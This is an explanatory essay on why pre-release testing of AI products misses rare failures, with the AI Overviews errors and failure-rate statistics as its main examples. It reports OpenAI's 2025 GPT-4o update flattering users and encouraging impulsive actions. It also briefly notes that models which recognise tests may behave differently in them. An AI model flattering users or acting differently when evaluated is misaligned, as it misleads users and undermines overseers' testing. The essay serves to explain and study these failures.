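# Why pre-release testing misses rare failures in AI products with billions of queries a day

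## How AI products are tested before release, and the case of AI Overviews

On 14 May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States who used its search engine. An AI Overview is a summary that a language model writes in answer to a search. It appears at or near the top of the results page and links to web pages that support it. Reid (2024), writing as Google's head of Search, announced the launch in *Generative AI in Search* and expected hundreds of millions of people to have the feature that week. Volunteers had been trying it for a year under the name Search Generative Experience (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*), and Reid said they had used it billions of times.

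Within days people were posting bad answers on social media. One overview contained advice to use non-toxic glue to keep cheese on pizza, and another a claim that geologists recommend eating one rock per day, according to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (2024). The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, traced the glue advice to a joke comment in a ten-year-old thread on Reddit, a discussion site. The overview also included the comment's quantity, about an eighth of a cup, to mix into the sauce. The rock advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

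Google had tested AI Overviews before release, and the failures that followed are a well-documented example of a general problem. A company can check thousands or perhaps millions of responses before release, but users of a large product send billions of queries a day, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still occur many times a day after release.

A query here is one request to the product, either a search or a message to a chatbot together with the conversation before it. Query volume is the number of queries the product answers in a stated period, usually a day. A failure is a response that breaks a stated standard. The standard matters because a response can be false without being harmful, or true and still against the company's policy. The failure rate is the share of responses that are failures. Companies sometimes publish a rate per unique query, per conversation or per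 user instead, which changes the figure. If a thousand people ask the same question and all get the same false answer, that counts as a thousand failing responses but one failing unique query.

### Google's account of its testing

On 30 May 2024 Google published Reid's explanation. She wrote that the company had tested AI Overviews extensively, and she listed three kinds of test:

- red-teaming, in which people deliberately search for queries that make the product fail
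- evaluations on samples of typical user queries
- trials on a proportion of search traffic.

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) adds that the company used its standing programme of human quality raters and side-by-side comparisons, and that some of the red-teaming used new approaches to problems specific to generative AI. Neither account gives the sample sizes, the share of traffic or the amount of red-teaming. Outsiders can therefore tell that Google ran the usual kinds of test, but not how rare a failure those tests could have found.

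Reid said errors got through because no test matches millions of people using the feature, many of them with novel searches. Some of the new searches were nonsensical and looked to Google like attempts to produce errors. Goodwin's *Head of Google Search*, citing a CNBC report, describes a company meeting where Reid told staff that Google should test extensively but "we won't always find everything", and that it would have to respond to problems it had missed.

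She also argued that most errors came from misreading the query, misreading the language of a page, or having little good material to draw on, rather than from the model making things up. Google ties the model to its ordinary ranking system and designed the overviews to show only information that top web results support.

### Why the rocks question was hard to anticipate

AI Overviews answered badly when asked how many rocks to eat because hardly anyone had written seriously about the question. Practically nobody had asked Google about it before the screenshots spread, and Reid pointed readers to the public search statistics to check. Search specialists call this lack of material a data void, a term Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined in 2018 for queries, often obscure ones, that turn up few or no results.

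One of the few pages that did address the question was ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), an excerpt from a joke article in the Onion. ResFrac, a geological software company, had posted it on its website because the man in the Onion's photograph was one of the company's advisers. The ranking system returned this page, and the model summarised it faithfully. The technology journalist Tom Warren wrote, in a post that The Journal reproduced, that the rocks answer had also appeared in featured snippets, the older boxes in which Google shows an extract from a web page. If so, the weakness lay at least partly in the search results and not only in the language model.

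A sample of typical queries would almost certainly not have contained this one. A red-teamer might have tried something like it, since absurd questions are a natural way to test a new product. But the supply of absurd questions is endless, and the tester would have needed one that matched an existing piece of satire and had no serious page to outrank it. Golebiewski and boyd observe in *Data Voids* that most data voids are harmless until some event makes many people search for the same term, and in this case the screenshots were that event.

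Novel and nonsensical queries do not account for every error, though, since some overviews were wrong about ordinary subjects. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* lists an overview according to which only 17 American presidents had been white and one had been Muslim. The Journal reports another that named the python as the mammal with the most bones. Reid conceded that the system had misread web pages in a small number of cases, and the error about presidents may be one of them.

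Google made more than a dozen technical changes in response. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an overview, and it limited the use of satire and humour as sources. It restricted the use of forum posts and other user-written material where the advice could mislead, and it stopped showing overviews for some queries where they had not proved helpful. It also further refined its safeguards for health searches. Reid stressed that Google looks for changes that improve broad groups of queries, including queries nobody has sent yet, rather than fixing queries one at a time. She also said that content policy violations occurred on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that showed an overview.

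Many of the screenshots were fakes. Google said that overviews on leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared, and Reid told staff that people had made templates for producing false ones. The number of viral screenshots could therefore overstate the failure rate, but it could also understate it, since most people who get a bad answer presumably never post it. Platformer's reporter confirmed that the rocks answer was genuine and that overviews were recommending eating one to three rocks a day.

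AI Overviews has changed a good deal since then. It had over 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026).

### The usual sequence of checks

Other developers run much the same series of checks as Google, and four of them recur.

The developer starts with a test set, a fixed collection of queries that it runs through the product before release. A person or another model marks each response as a pass or a failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes test sets for areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality.

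Red-teaming happens next or at the same time. OpenAI has both staff and outsiders red-team its most capable models and risky new products. It also has experienced employees simply talk to each new model to see whether anything feels wrong.

In a staged rollout, a company releases a product to a small share of users or traffic, then to progressively larger shares. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* explains that the company usually starts a trial with 0.1% of people and compares them with a control group. Google mainly measures things such as clicks and abandoned searches, which are weak evidence of whether an answer is true.

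After release, staff monitor user feedback and outside reports and correct the errors they find. Google learned at this stage about the AI Overviews answers that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza.

Google reports running 719,326 quality tests with human raters, 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 16,871 experiments on live traffic for Search as a whole in 2023, which led to 4,781 launches. Companies also keep adding new kinds of tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a simulated deployment that the company now runs in addition to targeted evaluations and red-teaming.

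### Three reasons a test misses a failure

Some tests include too few queries to catch rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a false answer once in every 100,000 responses, and the developer grades 10,000 responses to queries drawn at random from real traffic. The expected number of failures in the test is 0.1, and about nine times in ten the developer will see none. At one billion queries a day, the same failure rate means about 10,000 false answers daily. Developers cannot test every query either. Huffman (2008), in *Search evaluation at Google*, wrote that the search engine received many millions of queries every day that Google had never seen before and would never see again. His team therefore measured quality on representative samples. This works well for measuring average quality, but a sample small enough to grade will usually contain no examples of a very rare failure.

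Testing more queries does not help if they are not the kind that cause failures. In March 2024 Google tried AI Overviews on a small percentage of American search traffic. Schwartz reported in *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface* that Google began with queries for which it thought generative AI would be especially helpful and had high confidence in the quality, such as how to get marks off painted walls. Google could have run ten million queries of that sort without finding out how AI Overviews would answer a question about eating rocks.

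Distribution shift is a difference between the queries tested and those that arrive after release. A launch can itself cause one, as it did when people tried to trip up AI Overviews. The choice of sample can also mislead. Huffman describes a proposal to make Google's handling of synonyms more aggressive. It looked quite positive on an unweighted sample of the affected queries. His team then weighted the sample by how much each change would affect users, and found that the proposal went much too far. In Chinese, it had treated "small" and "big" as synonyms.

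Testers can also encounter a failure without it stopping the release. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The behaviour was not rare, and testers could have seen it before release. But the test results looked good, none of the evaluations that governed release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

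A larger test would not have changed this result, because the graders were not looking for the fault. The rocks answer could have been missed in the same way. A grader told to check only whether the linked page supports the overview would have passed it, since the page does recommend a small rock a day. This may also be why billions of uses in the volunteer trial gave less protection than one might expect. The developer learns of a failure during use only if somebody recognises and reports it.

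In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues similarly complain that most existing safety evaluations cover too little, are unrepresentative and are generally recognisable as tests. The first two faults amount to too few queries and the wrong queries. The third is perhaps best treated as another case of the wrong queries, because a model that can tell a test from a real conversation may behave differently in the test.

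### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few people send the query that triggers it, or because the query triggers it only occasionally. The advice to eat rocks was a rare-input failure, since hardly anybody asked the question, but those who did could get the bad answer. Rare-output failures occur because a language model can give different answers to the same query. If a chatbot correctly answers a common question about a painkiller dose 9,999 times in 10,000, a tester who asks once will very likely see a correct answer and miss the failure.

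Two products can have the same failure rate even if one fails only on certain queries and the other can fail on any query. For example, products A and B could each fail on one response in 10,000. In product A, queries that make up one ten-thousandth of traffic fail every time, and all others are safe. In product B, every query fails once in 10,000 tries. If a tester draws 10,000 queries at random from traffic and runs each once, the expected number of failures is one for either product, and the chance of seeing none is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37%.

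Now the tester runs the same 10,000 queries ten times. For product B, that makes 100,000 separate chances to fail, and the probability of seeing no failures falls to about 1 in 22,000. Repetition does not help with product A, because a set that contained no failing query the first time still contains none the tenth time. The chance of a clean result stays at 37%. Testers need new queries to find rare-input failures, but they can also find rare-output failures on common queries by repeating the ones they have. A rare query that fails only occasionally is harder to catch than either, since the tester has to think of it and then ask it many times.

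The distinction between rare-input and rare-output failures also matters after release. Reid suggested that anyone who came across a suspicious screenshot should run the search themselves. This is a fair test for a rare-input failure, if the company has not already fixed it. But for a rare-output failure, it will usually make a genuine screenshot look fake, because the bad answer may not appear again on the second try.

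Faults in the infrastructure around a model can be just as hard to identify. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic had difficulty telling the first complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only when they became more frequent late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to a passage from the postmortem quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*. Privacy rules that limit when engineers may look at users' conversations also made the faulty responses harder to find and reproduce.

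## Turning a failure rate into a number of failures

To find how many failures to expect in a day, multiply the number of queries by the failure rate. If a product answers N queries and each response has a probability p of being a failure, then:

expected failures = N × p

If a chatbot answers a billion queries a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one of every million responses, it will give dangerous advice about 1,000 times a day. This calculation requires a rate per response, so it can't directly use Google's 2024 figure for content policy violations, which is per unique query.

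The chance of at least one failure takes another step. Each response is acceptable with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another no more or less likely, then all N responses are acceptable with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. So:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − e^(−Np)

If the expected number of failures is 0.1, the chance of at least one is 9.5%. That chance rises to 63% when the expected number is 1 and 95% when it is 3. The table shows the expected number of failures a day.

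| Failure rate per response | 1 million queries a day | 1 billion queries a day | 10 billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 | 10 |

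If a model fails in a particular way once in 10 million queries, a product that answers a million queries a day will fail this way about once every ten days. If another company puts the same model into a product that answers a billion queries a day, that product will fail this way about 100 times a day, even though the failure rate is the same.

The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the failure rate a company needs. At a billion queries a day, a company that will accept one failure a day needs a rate of 1 in 1 billion, and one that will accept only one a year needs 1 in 365 billion. One a year is an average, so the chance of at least one failure in any given year is still 63%. For a 95% chance of a year with no failures, the rate would have to be about 1 in 7 trillion.

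### Current query volumes

Google answers more than 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) attributes this figure to internal Google data from January 2025. Published totals can lag well behind actual traffic. According to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*, the best official figure from 2016 until the new one came out was "trillions", which Google confirmed could safely be read as 2 trillion or more.

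Five trillion is probably too low by now. In October 2026, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

The latest official figure for ChatGPT is more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a compilation by the marketing company Superlines. Elfsight, a software vendor, dates that figure to the middle of 2025, and it is probably low now. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI has more than a billion active users, and OpenAI has found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Even at 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in a million responses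 happens 2,500 times a day.

### Why failures come in clusters

The formula for the expected number of failures holds whether or not failures are independent, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure requires independence. Failures in AI products often have a common cause. For example, if a misleading web page produces a false summary, everyone who asks the relevant question can get it.

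*Google's AI Overviews spew millions of false answers per hour* (2026), Awesome Capital's repost of a New York Post article, gives the example of a joke blog post in which Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, named himself among the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, Google's AI summaries were repeating the claim as fact, so a single post could misinform anyone who asked about the subject.

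Stored answers could have a similar effect. If a company saves a response and reuses it whenever someone sends the same query, one bad response reaches everyone who asks until the company replaces it. A rare-output failure would then behave like a failure that the query always triggers.

Suppose a product answers a billion queries a day and has a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, so it averages 100 failures a day. Those failures could come one at a time, or a single incident could affect 100 or 10,000 people. The table compares the three cases, assuming that incidents are independent and that each is over within a day.

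| People affected by each incident | Average number of incidents | Days with no failures | Standard deviation of the daily count | Failures on the worst day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 a day | practically none | 10 | about 130 |
| 100 | 1 a day | 37% | 100 | about 500 |
| 10,000 | 1 every 100 days | 99% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Every row averages 100 failures a day. The standard deviation, which measures how much the daily count varies around that average, is the square root of the product of the average and the number of people each incident affects. In the last row, that is the square root of 100 × 10,000, or 1,000.

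When failures cluster, the formula for the chance of at least one failure should use the expected number of incidents instead of the expected number of failures. In the last row, the expected number of incidents is 0.01 a day, so the chance of any failure on a given day is about 1%. Using the 100 expected failures instead would make a failure look certain every day.

Clustering can mislead a company that measures its failure rate over a short period. In the last row, a 30-day month has a 74% chance of containing no incident. A company that watched the product for a month would probably record no failures, and it might conclude that the product was far safer than it is.

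Publicity is worse, because it also raises the average failure rate. Suppose ten people a day send a query that always produces a bad answer. If the product handles a billion queries a day, that query causes 1 failure in every 100 million responses. Then somebody posts a screenshot, and 500,000 people try the query the next day. It now causes 1 failure in every 2,000 responses, although nobody has changed the model. Most of those people want to see the bad answer and are unlikely to believe it, so the harm probably grows much less than the number of failures.

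Big news events also bunch queries together. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) followed trending American searches for 40 days in March and April 2026. On 2 April, when the Artemis II Moon mission launched, there were about 1.9 times as many trending queries as on an average day, and 32.1% of them showed an overview, compared with 13.7% over the whole period. As a result, there were about 4.5 times the usual number of trending queries with an overview. On 16 March, the day of the Oscars coverage and the selection for the main American college basketball tournament, there were about 3.6 times the usual number. The researchers found no general tendency for busier topics to show more overviews, so the higher share on those two days may have had other causes.

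These are counts of different queries, and the number of people sending them can rise at the same time. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google Search use reached an all-time high during the football World Cup. A company that plans for the average day will have too few people checking answers on days like these.

### The estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

In April 2026 the New York Times published a much-repeated estimate that Google's AI Overviews gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, or hundreds of thousands a minute. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* reproduces the opening of the article, where these figures appear. The newspaper had asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often the overviews were right.

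Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions OpenAI built to test language models. It ran them first in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. According to Oumi's blog, an automated browser typed each question into Google. If no overview appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. It then saved the overview's text and the pages it cited. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited pages supported each statement. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

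The estimate is easy to rebuild:

- Five trillion searches a year, divided by 8,760 hours, is about 571 million searches an hour.
- If 9% of them produce a wrong answer, that is about 51 million wrong answers an hour, or roughly 860,000 a minute.

TechSpot rounded the error rate up to 10% and got more than 57 million errors an hour. The October error rate of 15% would give 86 million.

The arithmetic is right, but it counts every search as showing an overview and applies the SimpleQA error rate to real searches.

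Google disputed the analysis, which it said had "serious holes". Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, gives the company's objections most fully:

- Oumi used one AI model to grade another, and the grader could make mistakes of its own.
- SimpleQA is old and known for being full of errors, including incorrect target answers.
- The questions are artificial and do not reflect what people actually search for on Google.
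- AI Overviews uses Gemini models, which Google says lead the industry in accuracy, and it meets the same quality standard as the rest of Search.

According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, Google also said that AI Overviews relies on the company's ranking and safety systems to reduce spam, and that the company has long warned users that AI responses can contain mistakes.

The objection about AI graders is fair but probably minor. Checking thousands of responses by hand is slow, and Oumi points out that Google uses AI graders too. Oumi had people check a small sample of its graders' decisions and allowed for the errors they found. One sample used to check HallOumi contained 25 accurate overviews, too few to rule out a modest bias. Some coverage wrongly described HallOumi as the judge of accuracy, but Oumi used GPT-5 for that.

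Errors in SimpleQA could matter more. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a version it made by checking about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. If faulty target answers accounted for three of the nine percentage points of measured error, the true error rate would be 6%, and the estimate would fall by a third, from 51 million wrong answers an hour to 34 million.

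Google's point about the choice of questions is more serious. OpenAI's trainers wrote questions with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and kept only those that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. The questions are therefore harder than average, at least for those older models. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models without internet access, and the questions should be easier for a system that can look things up.

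Real searches also include requests for advice, product comparisons and questions about today's news. AI Overviews may be more than 91% accurate on common questions and less accurate on some of these, but SimpleQA can't show whether this is true. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid". He defended testing the product through its ordinary search page, since outside researchers have no better access. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology complained that Google had disputed the figure without publishing comprehensive accuracy data of its own.

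Oumi analysed only overviews whose citations all pointed to particular passages that it could find, so the 91% describes a subset of the 4,326 questions. It also searched repeatedly until an overview appeared, which may have brought in questions for which most users would see none. Google says it shows overviews where it has high confidence in their quality. If that confidence is well founded, the extra overviews would be worse than the ones people usually see.

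The number of wrong answers also doesn't show how many people were left worse informed. The Decoder notes that Oumi did not test whether the same people would have done better with ordinary search results, which also contain mistakes.

### How many searches show an overview

Since only some searches show an overview, the formula needs a third factor:

wrong overviews = searches × share of searches that show an overview × error rate of those overviews

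Xu and colleagues give one estimate of the missing share. Every day they took the trending queries in 19 subject categories from Google Trends, Google's public record of popular searches, and ran each in a fresh browser with no search history. Of 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7%) showed an overview. At that rate Google would show about 78 million overviews an hour, and a 9% error rate would mean about 7 million wrong ones, roughly a seventh of the original estimate.

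Other sources use different figures for the share of searches that show an overview. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes half and arrives at 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a comparison of published measurements, cites a share of 65.6% for 11,500 benchmark queries run in December 2025. The table applies the same 9% error rate to each share.

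| Share of searches that show an overview | Where the share comes from | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | implicit in the original estimate | 51 million |
| 65.6% | benchmark queries, December 2025 | 34 million |
| 50% | Chandler's assumption | 26 million |
| 16.0% | trending queries, without repeats | 8.2 million |
| 13.7% | trending queries, all runs | 7.0 million |

The rates vary so much mainly because the queries differ. Xu and colleagues found that 64.7% of queries phrased as questions showed an overview, against 9.5% of the rest. Overviews appeared for 3.4% of two-word queries and 58.1% of queries of six words or more. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which analyses the real searches of a panel of users in March 2025, also reports that longer queries, questions and full sentences led to more overviews.

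Trending queries are a poor sample of all Google searches. More than half of those in the study were about sport, where overviews were uncommon, and fewer than 8% were questions. If questions made up 30% of searches, and overviews still appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries, the overall share would be about 26%. That would nearly double the estimate, to 13 million wrong overviews an hour.

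The researchers also ran each query about once for each day it trended, regardless of how many people searched for it. A query sent by two million people therefore counted the same as one sent by two thousand, but the formula requires a share of searches. Some queries counted more than once because they trended for several days or appeared in more than one category. Counting each distinct query equally raised the share from 13.7% to 16.0%.

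The study also covers only the United States, from a single location in Virginia, and the researchers warn that it may not represent rarer or less time-sensitive queries. This limitation especially matters for studying rare-input failures, because only popular queries trend.

The true share is probably rising. In *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Kanchwala reports that Pichai said queries in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, are about three times as long as traditional ones. If people start writing longer queries in ordinary searches too, more of those searches will show an overview. AI Mode also writes its own answers, which an estimate that counts only overviews leaves out.

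The error rate is just as uncertain. If 2% of overviews on real searches were wrong, a figure chosen for illustration, and overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, Google would still show about 1.6 million wrong overviews an hour, or 38 million a day. The claim that AI Overviews gives millions of wrong answers a day therefore holds even under quite generous assumptions. The claim of tens of millions an hour holds only if a high share of searches show overviews and the error rate is close to the one on SimpleQA, and nobody outside Google can currently check either condition.

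### Counting answers and counting claims

Oumi's 91% refers to the question asked. An overview that gets the date of a museum's opening right passes, even if it goes on to say something false about the founder. Xu and colleagues used another definition of failure. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, break each overview into separate factual claims and compare every claim with the full text of the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% were unsupported:

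- For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

An unsupported claim may still be true, and some of these were probably supported. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, so they could not check claims that relied on those pages. If those sites supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also hard to check because the cited pages had often changed by the time the program read them. In the climate category, which was mostly weather, only 48% of claims passed.

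The grading seems to have been accurate. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, agreed with 98, and found the remaining two too lenient.

About 11% of claims were unsupported, but the average overview contained about 13 claims, so 58.1% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. If unsupported claims were scattered independently, the share of 13-claim overviews with none would be 0.89 to the power 13, or about 22%. The actual share of overviews with none was 41.9%, nearly twice that. Part of the gap arises because some overviews are short, but unsupported claims also seem to cluster, so that a few overviews contain many of them.

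The next table applies several definitions to the same 78 million overviews an hour. It assumes that the rates in the two studies hold for all overviews, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

| Definition of failure | Failure rate | Failures an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Overview answers the question wrongly (Oumi) | 9% of overviews | 7 million overviews |
| Overview has at least one unsupported claim (Xu and colleagues) | 58.1% of overviews | 45 million overviews |
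| Fewer than half of the overview's claims are supported | 2.7% of overviews | 2.1 million overviews |
| None of the overview's claims are supported | 0.85% of overviews | 0.7 million overviews |
| A claim is unsupported | 11.0% of claims | 110 million claims |
| A cited page contradicts a claim | 2.7% of claims | 27 million claims |

For the same product at the same query volume, somebody could report 110 million failures an hour to alarm readers or 0.7 million to reassure them.

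Even two counts of "unsupported claims" may not be comparable. Oumi found that 33% of claims were unsupported, three times the rate Xu and colleagues found. Oumi's questions were harder, and it gave its grader only the passage each citation pointed to and the page's title and address, while Xu and colleagues gave theirs the whole page. A claim supported elsewhere on the page could therefore fail Oumi's test but pass Xu and colleagues' test.

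Whether a product is getting better or worse can depend on how failure is defined. Between October and February, the share of overviews that answered wrongly fell from 15% to 9%, but the share of correct overviews whose sources did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. Together, these figures mean that about 54% of overviews were both correct and fully supported in October, but only about 40% in February. The change of model therefore cut failures by two-fifths if only wrong answers count, but increased them by more than a quarter if correct answers without full support count too.

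## Measuring how much of the traffic a sample covers

The calculations so far treated the failure rate as known, but a tester has to estimate it from a sample of queries. A query missing from the sample could fail without the tester finding out. The unseen share, which statisticians call the missing mass, is the share of future traffic made up of queries absent from the sample.

The unseen share is usually large for search engines and chatbots because their traffic is heavy-tailed. A few queries, such as the names of big websites, are very common, but there are so many different rare queries that together they make up a large share of the traffic.

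### Zipf's law

Zipf's law is a simple model of a heavy-tailed distribution. If you rank queries from the most common to the least common, the query ranked r has a frequency proportional to 1/r. The second query is half as common as the first, and the hundredth is a hundredth as common. If there are N different queries, the K most common cover this share of traffic:

coverage = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

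Each sum is very close to the natural logarithm of its last rank plus 0.577. Suppose there are 1 billion different queries and the developer tests the million most common. The top sum is 14.39 and the bottom sum is 21.30, so the test set covers about 68% of traffic. If the product answers a billion queries a day, the other 32% is about 324 million queries a day.

Under Zipf's law, a test set ten times as large covers only about 11 percentage points more of the traffic. The developer would need about 119 million queries to cover 90% of traffic and about 808 million to cover 99%.

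Real distributions can be steeper or flatter than this. A more general version of the law makes frequency proportional to 1/r^s, where s = 1 gives the original. The table uses the same billion different queries and the same test set of the million most common.

| Exponent s | Traffic covered | Untested queries a day, out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24% | 759 million |
| 0.9 | 43% | 566 million |
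| 1.0 | 68% | 324 million |
| 1.1 | 87% | 134 million |
| 1.2 | 96% | 43 million |

Lowering the exponent from 1.1 to 0.9 more than quadruples the untested traffic, so a developer shouldn't rely on a guess at the exponent.

The idealised example is probably too optimistic for web search. *The Long Tail of Search* (2008), a post on the blog The Noisy Channel, gives figures from Hitwise, a web traffic measurement company. The top 100 search terms made up 5.7% of searches and the top 10,000 made up 18.5%. With an exponent of 1 and a billion different queries, those shares would be 24% and 46%. Going from the top 1,000 terms to the top 10,000 added 7.9 percentage points in the Hitwise data. The top million would cover about a third of searches if each further tenfold step added the same amount, and about half if the increases kept growing at the pace they had been.

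### Estimating the unseen share from a sample

Testers rarely know the exponent or the number of different queries. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, requires neither. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Draw n queries at random from production traffic, the queries that real users send.
2. Pick one of them at random, set it aside, and pretend it is the next query to arrive.
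3. That query is new to the rest of the sample only if it appears exactly once in the full sample.
4. If f₁ queries appear exactly once, the chance of having picked one of them is f₁/n.

So:

unseen share ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Strictly, this is the unseen share for a sample of n − 1 queries, but the difference is negligible in a large sample.

Suppose a tester draws a million queries and finds 500,000 different ones, of which 350,000 appear only once. Queries missing from the sample then make up about 350,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 35%, of the traffic. At a billion queries a day, that is about 350 million queries. Dividing by the number of different queries is an easy mistake, and would give 70%.

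The estimate is accurate for large samples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites results that put the error at about 1/√n for a sample of n queries, ignoring a logarithmic factor, for any distribution of queries. For a million queries, that is on the order of a tenth of a percentage point.

A random sample covers less traffic than a list of the most common queries of the same size, because many of the draws repeat popular queries. If a tester drew a million queries at random from the Zipf example, about 441,000 would appear only once, so about 44% of traffic would be unseen, compared with 32% for the list. But the list contains no rare queries, so the tester would learn nothing from it about how the product handles them.

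When the same person repeats a query, the unseen share can look too small. If somebody runs an odd search twice, it no longer counts as a query that appears once, even though nobody else may ever send it. Downey, Dumais and Horvitz (2007), in *Heads and Tails*, found this pattern in about 10 million queries from more than 250,000 people. Queries that only one person sent made up a significant fraction of the total, and queries that appeared only once made up a smaller fraction. A tester can correct for repeats by setting aside all of one user's queries instead of a single query, then counting how many of them nobody else in the sample sent.

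### How far the estimate can be extrapolated

The Good-Turing estimate applies to the next query. A tester may also want to know how many different new queries will arrive over the next day, which is harder to estimate.

Ecologists encountered it first. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, work out the answer with a formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956:

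118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75 new species

If the second sample is t times the size of the first, the formula becomes:

new queries = t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

Here f₂ is the number of queries that appear exactly twice, f₃ the number that appear three times, and so on. For a second sample of one query, the formula gives almost the same answer as Good-Turing.

The formula works well as long as the second sample is no larger than the first. Beyond that, the powers of t grow so quickly that the answer becomes useless. For a return trip of four years instead of two, applying the formula to Corbet's table would give 8,388 new species, although the table lists only 435 in total.

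Orlitsky and colleagues made the formula more stable by giving less weight to its later terms. They proved that their version can predict up to a value of t proportional to the logarithm of n, and that no method can do fundamentally better for every distribution. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so a sample of a million queries could support predictions about roughly the next 14 million, though the exact limit depends on how much error the tester will accept. A product with a billion queries a day receives 14 million in about 20 minutes.

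To predict further ahead, the tester has to assume something about the shape of the tail. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, assumes that it follows a power law, as Zipf's law does. He estimates the law's index, α, by dividing the number of queries seen once by the number of different queries:

new queries = different queries so far × ((1 + t)^α − 1)

In the earlier sample, α is 350,000 ÷ 500,000, or 0.7. Over the next billion queries, t is 1,000, and the formula predicts about 62 million distinct new queries.

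The tester can use the same assumption to estimate how much a larger sample would help. With an α of 0.7, a sample ten times as large would halve the unseen share, from 35% to about 18%. A sample of a billion queries would still leave about 4.4% unseen, or 44 million queries a day. However, this forecast depends on the tail keeping the same shape that far out, which the tester can't check with a million queries.

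### Google's figure of 15%

For nearly two decades, Google has published the share of its queries that it has never seen before. In 2007 Udi Manber, then a vice president of engineering, said 20–25% of the queries Google received that day were new, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *A Quarter of Google Searches Are Never Seen Before* (2007). Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) reports that Google changed the figure to 15% in 2013 and repeated it in 2017, 2018 and 2022. Search Engine Land's *Google reaffirms 15% of searches are new, never been searched before* quotes Google's usual wording, "15 percent of searches we see every day are new".

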